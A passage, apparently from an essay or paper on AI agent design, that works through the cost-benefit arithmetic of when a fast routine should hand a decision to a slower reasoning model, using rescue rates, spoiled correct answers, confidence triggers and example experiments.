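|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.76 | 1 | +0.76 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 |

The accuracy to use in this rule is the reasoning model's accuracy on the situations that the routine gets wrong. The model's overall accuracy of 88% can be used instead only if those situations are no harder for the model than the others. On the 141 situations that every competent fast system got wrong, the model was right 40% of the time, and at that accuracy reasoning would lose money.

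For the errors of one particular routine, the rescue rate is probably somewhere in between. JEV was wrong in 23.7% of situations and GPT-6.1 in 11.6%. Even if every error by GPT-6.1 fell on a situation that JEV also got wrong, GPT-6.1 would still correct

(23.7 − 11.6) / 23.7 = 51%

of JEV's errors. That is just above the break-even point in the table. The rate could fall as developers improve the routine, because they tend to fix the easier errors first. The chance of an error would fall too, so reasoning about every case would become harder to justify for both reasons.

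The simple rule also ignores right answers that reasoning spoils. If reasoning changes a fraction b of the routine's right answers into wrong ones, it pays only when

p × r × L − (1 − p) × b × L > c.

With a rescue rate of 88%, b must be below 0.78%, or about one right answer in 130. The routine is right so often that even a small b cancels most of the benefit. A reasoning model that was right 88% of the time on every kind of case would make things much worse, because it would spoil 12% of the answers that the routine gets right.

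Real corrections can easily exceed this limit. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave fast systems their own answers to the factual questions before asking them for a decision in realistic situations. For four of the systems, this repaired 25% to 34% of the errors they had made despite getting all the facts right, but spoiled 2% to 4% of their correct decisions. If a routine is right 98% of the time and each error is a loss of 100, spoiling 2% of its right answers would add an average loss of 1.96 per case. Reasoning with a rescue rate of 88% would save less than that, even if it used no resources.

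Whether to use general reasoning also depends on how much harm an error would do. For every 1,000 decisions, GPT-6.1 cost about $9.70 more than JEV and got 121 more right, so each additional right decision cost about 8 cents. That is a small price for preventing an error that sends peanut oil to someone with a peanut allergy. But in the household simulation, 86% to 90% of the competent fast systems' errors added at most one extra step. If an extra step costs less than 8 cents, letting the fast system make the mistake and recover is usually better.

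Choosing when to reason can matter more than improving the reasoning. If a guard picks out a group of cases in which the routine is wrong 20% of the time, and reasoning corrects only 40% of those errors, it prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8 per case and uses 1. The net benefit disappears only if reasoning also spoils at least 8.75% of the answers in the group that the routine got right.

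Low confidence was a fairly good trigger for a second attempt in the rule-list experiment. JEV tried again, with its own factual answers added, only when its confidence was below 70%, and its accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. It made a second attempt in 38% of situations and got about four-fifths of the benefit of always making one. It missed the other fifth because it was sometimes confident and wrong. This trigger would work much worse for a routine whose confidence stays high while it is failing, as KataGo's did.

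When an error would be very costly, the agent may do better to decline the task, as with the $1,000 parcel whose address the shop could not check reliably. If the routine is wrong 2% of the time and an error costs 1,000, reasoning that corrects 40% of those errors still leaves an expected cost of at least 13, so the agent should decline if doing so is safe and costs less than that.
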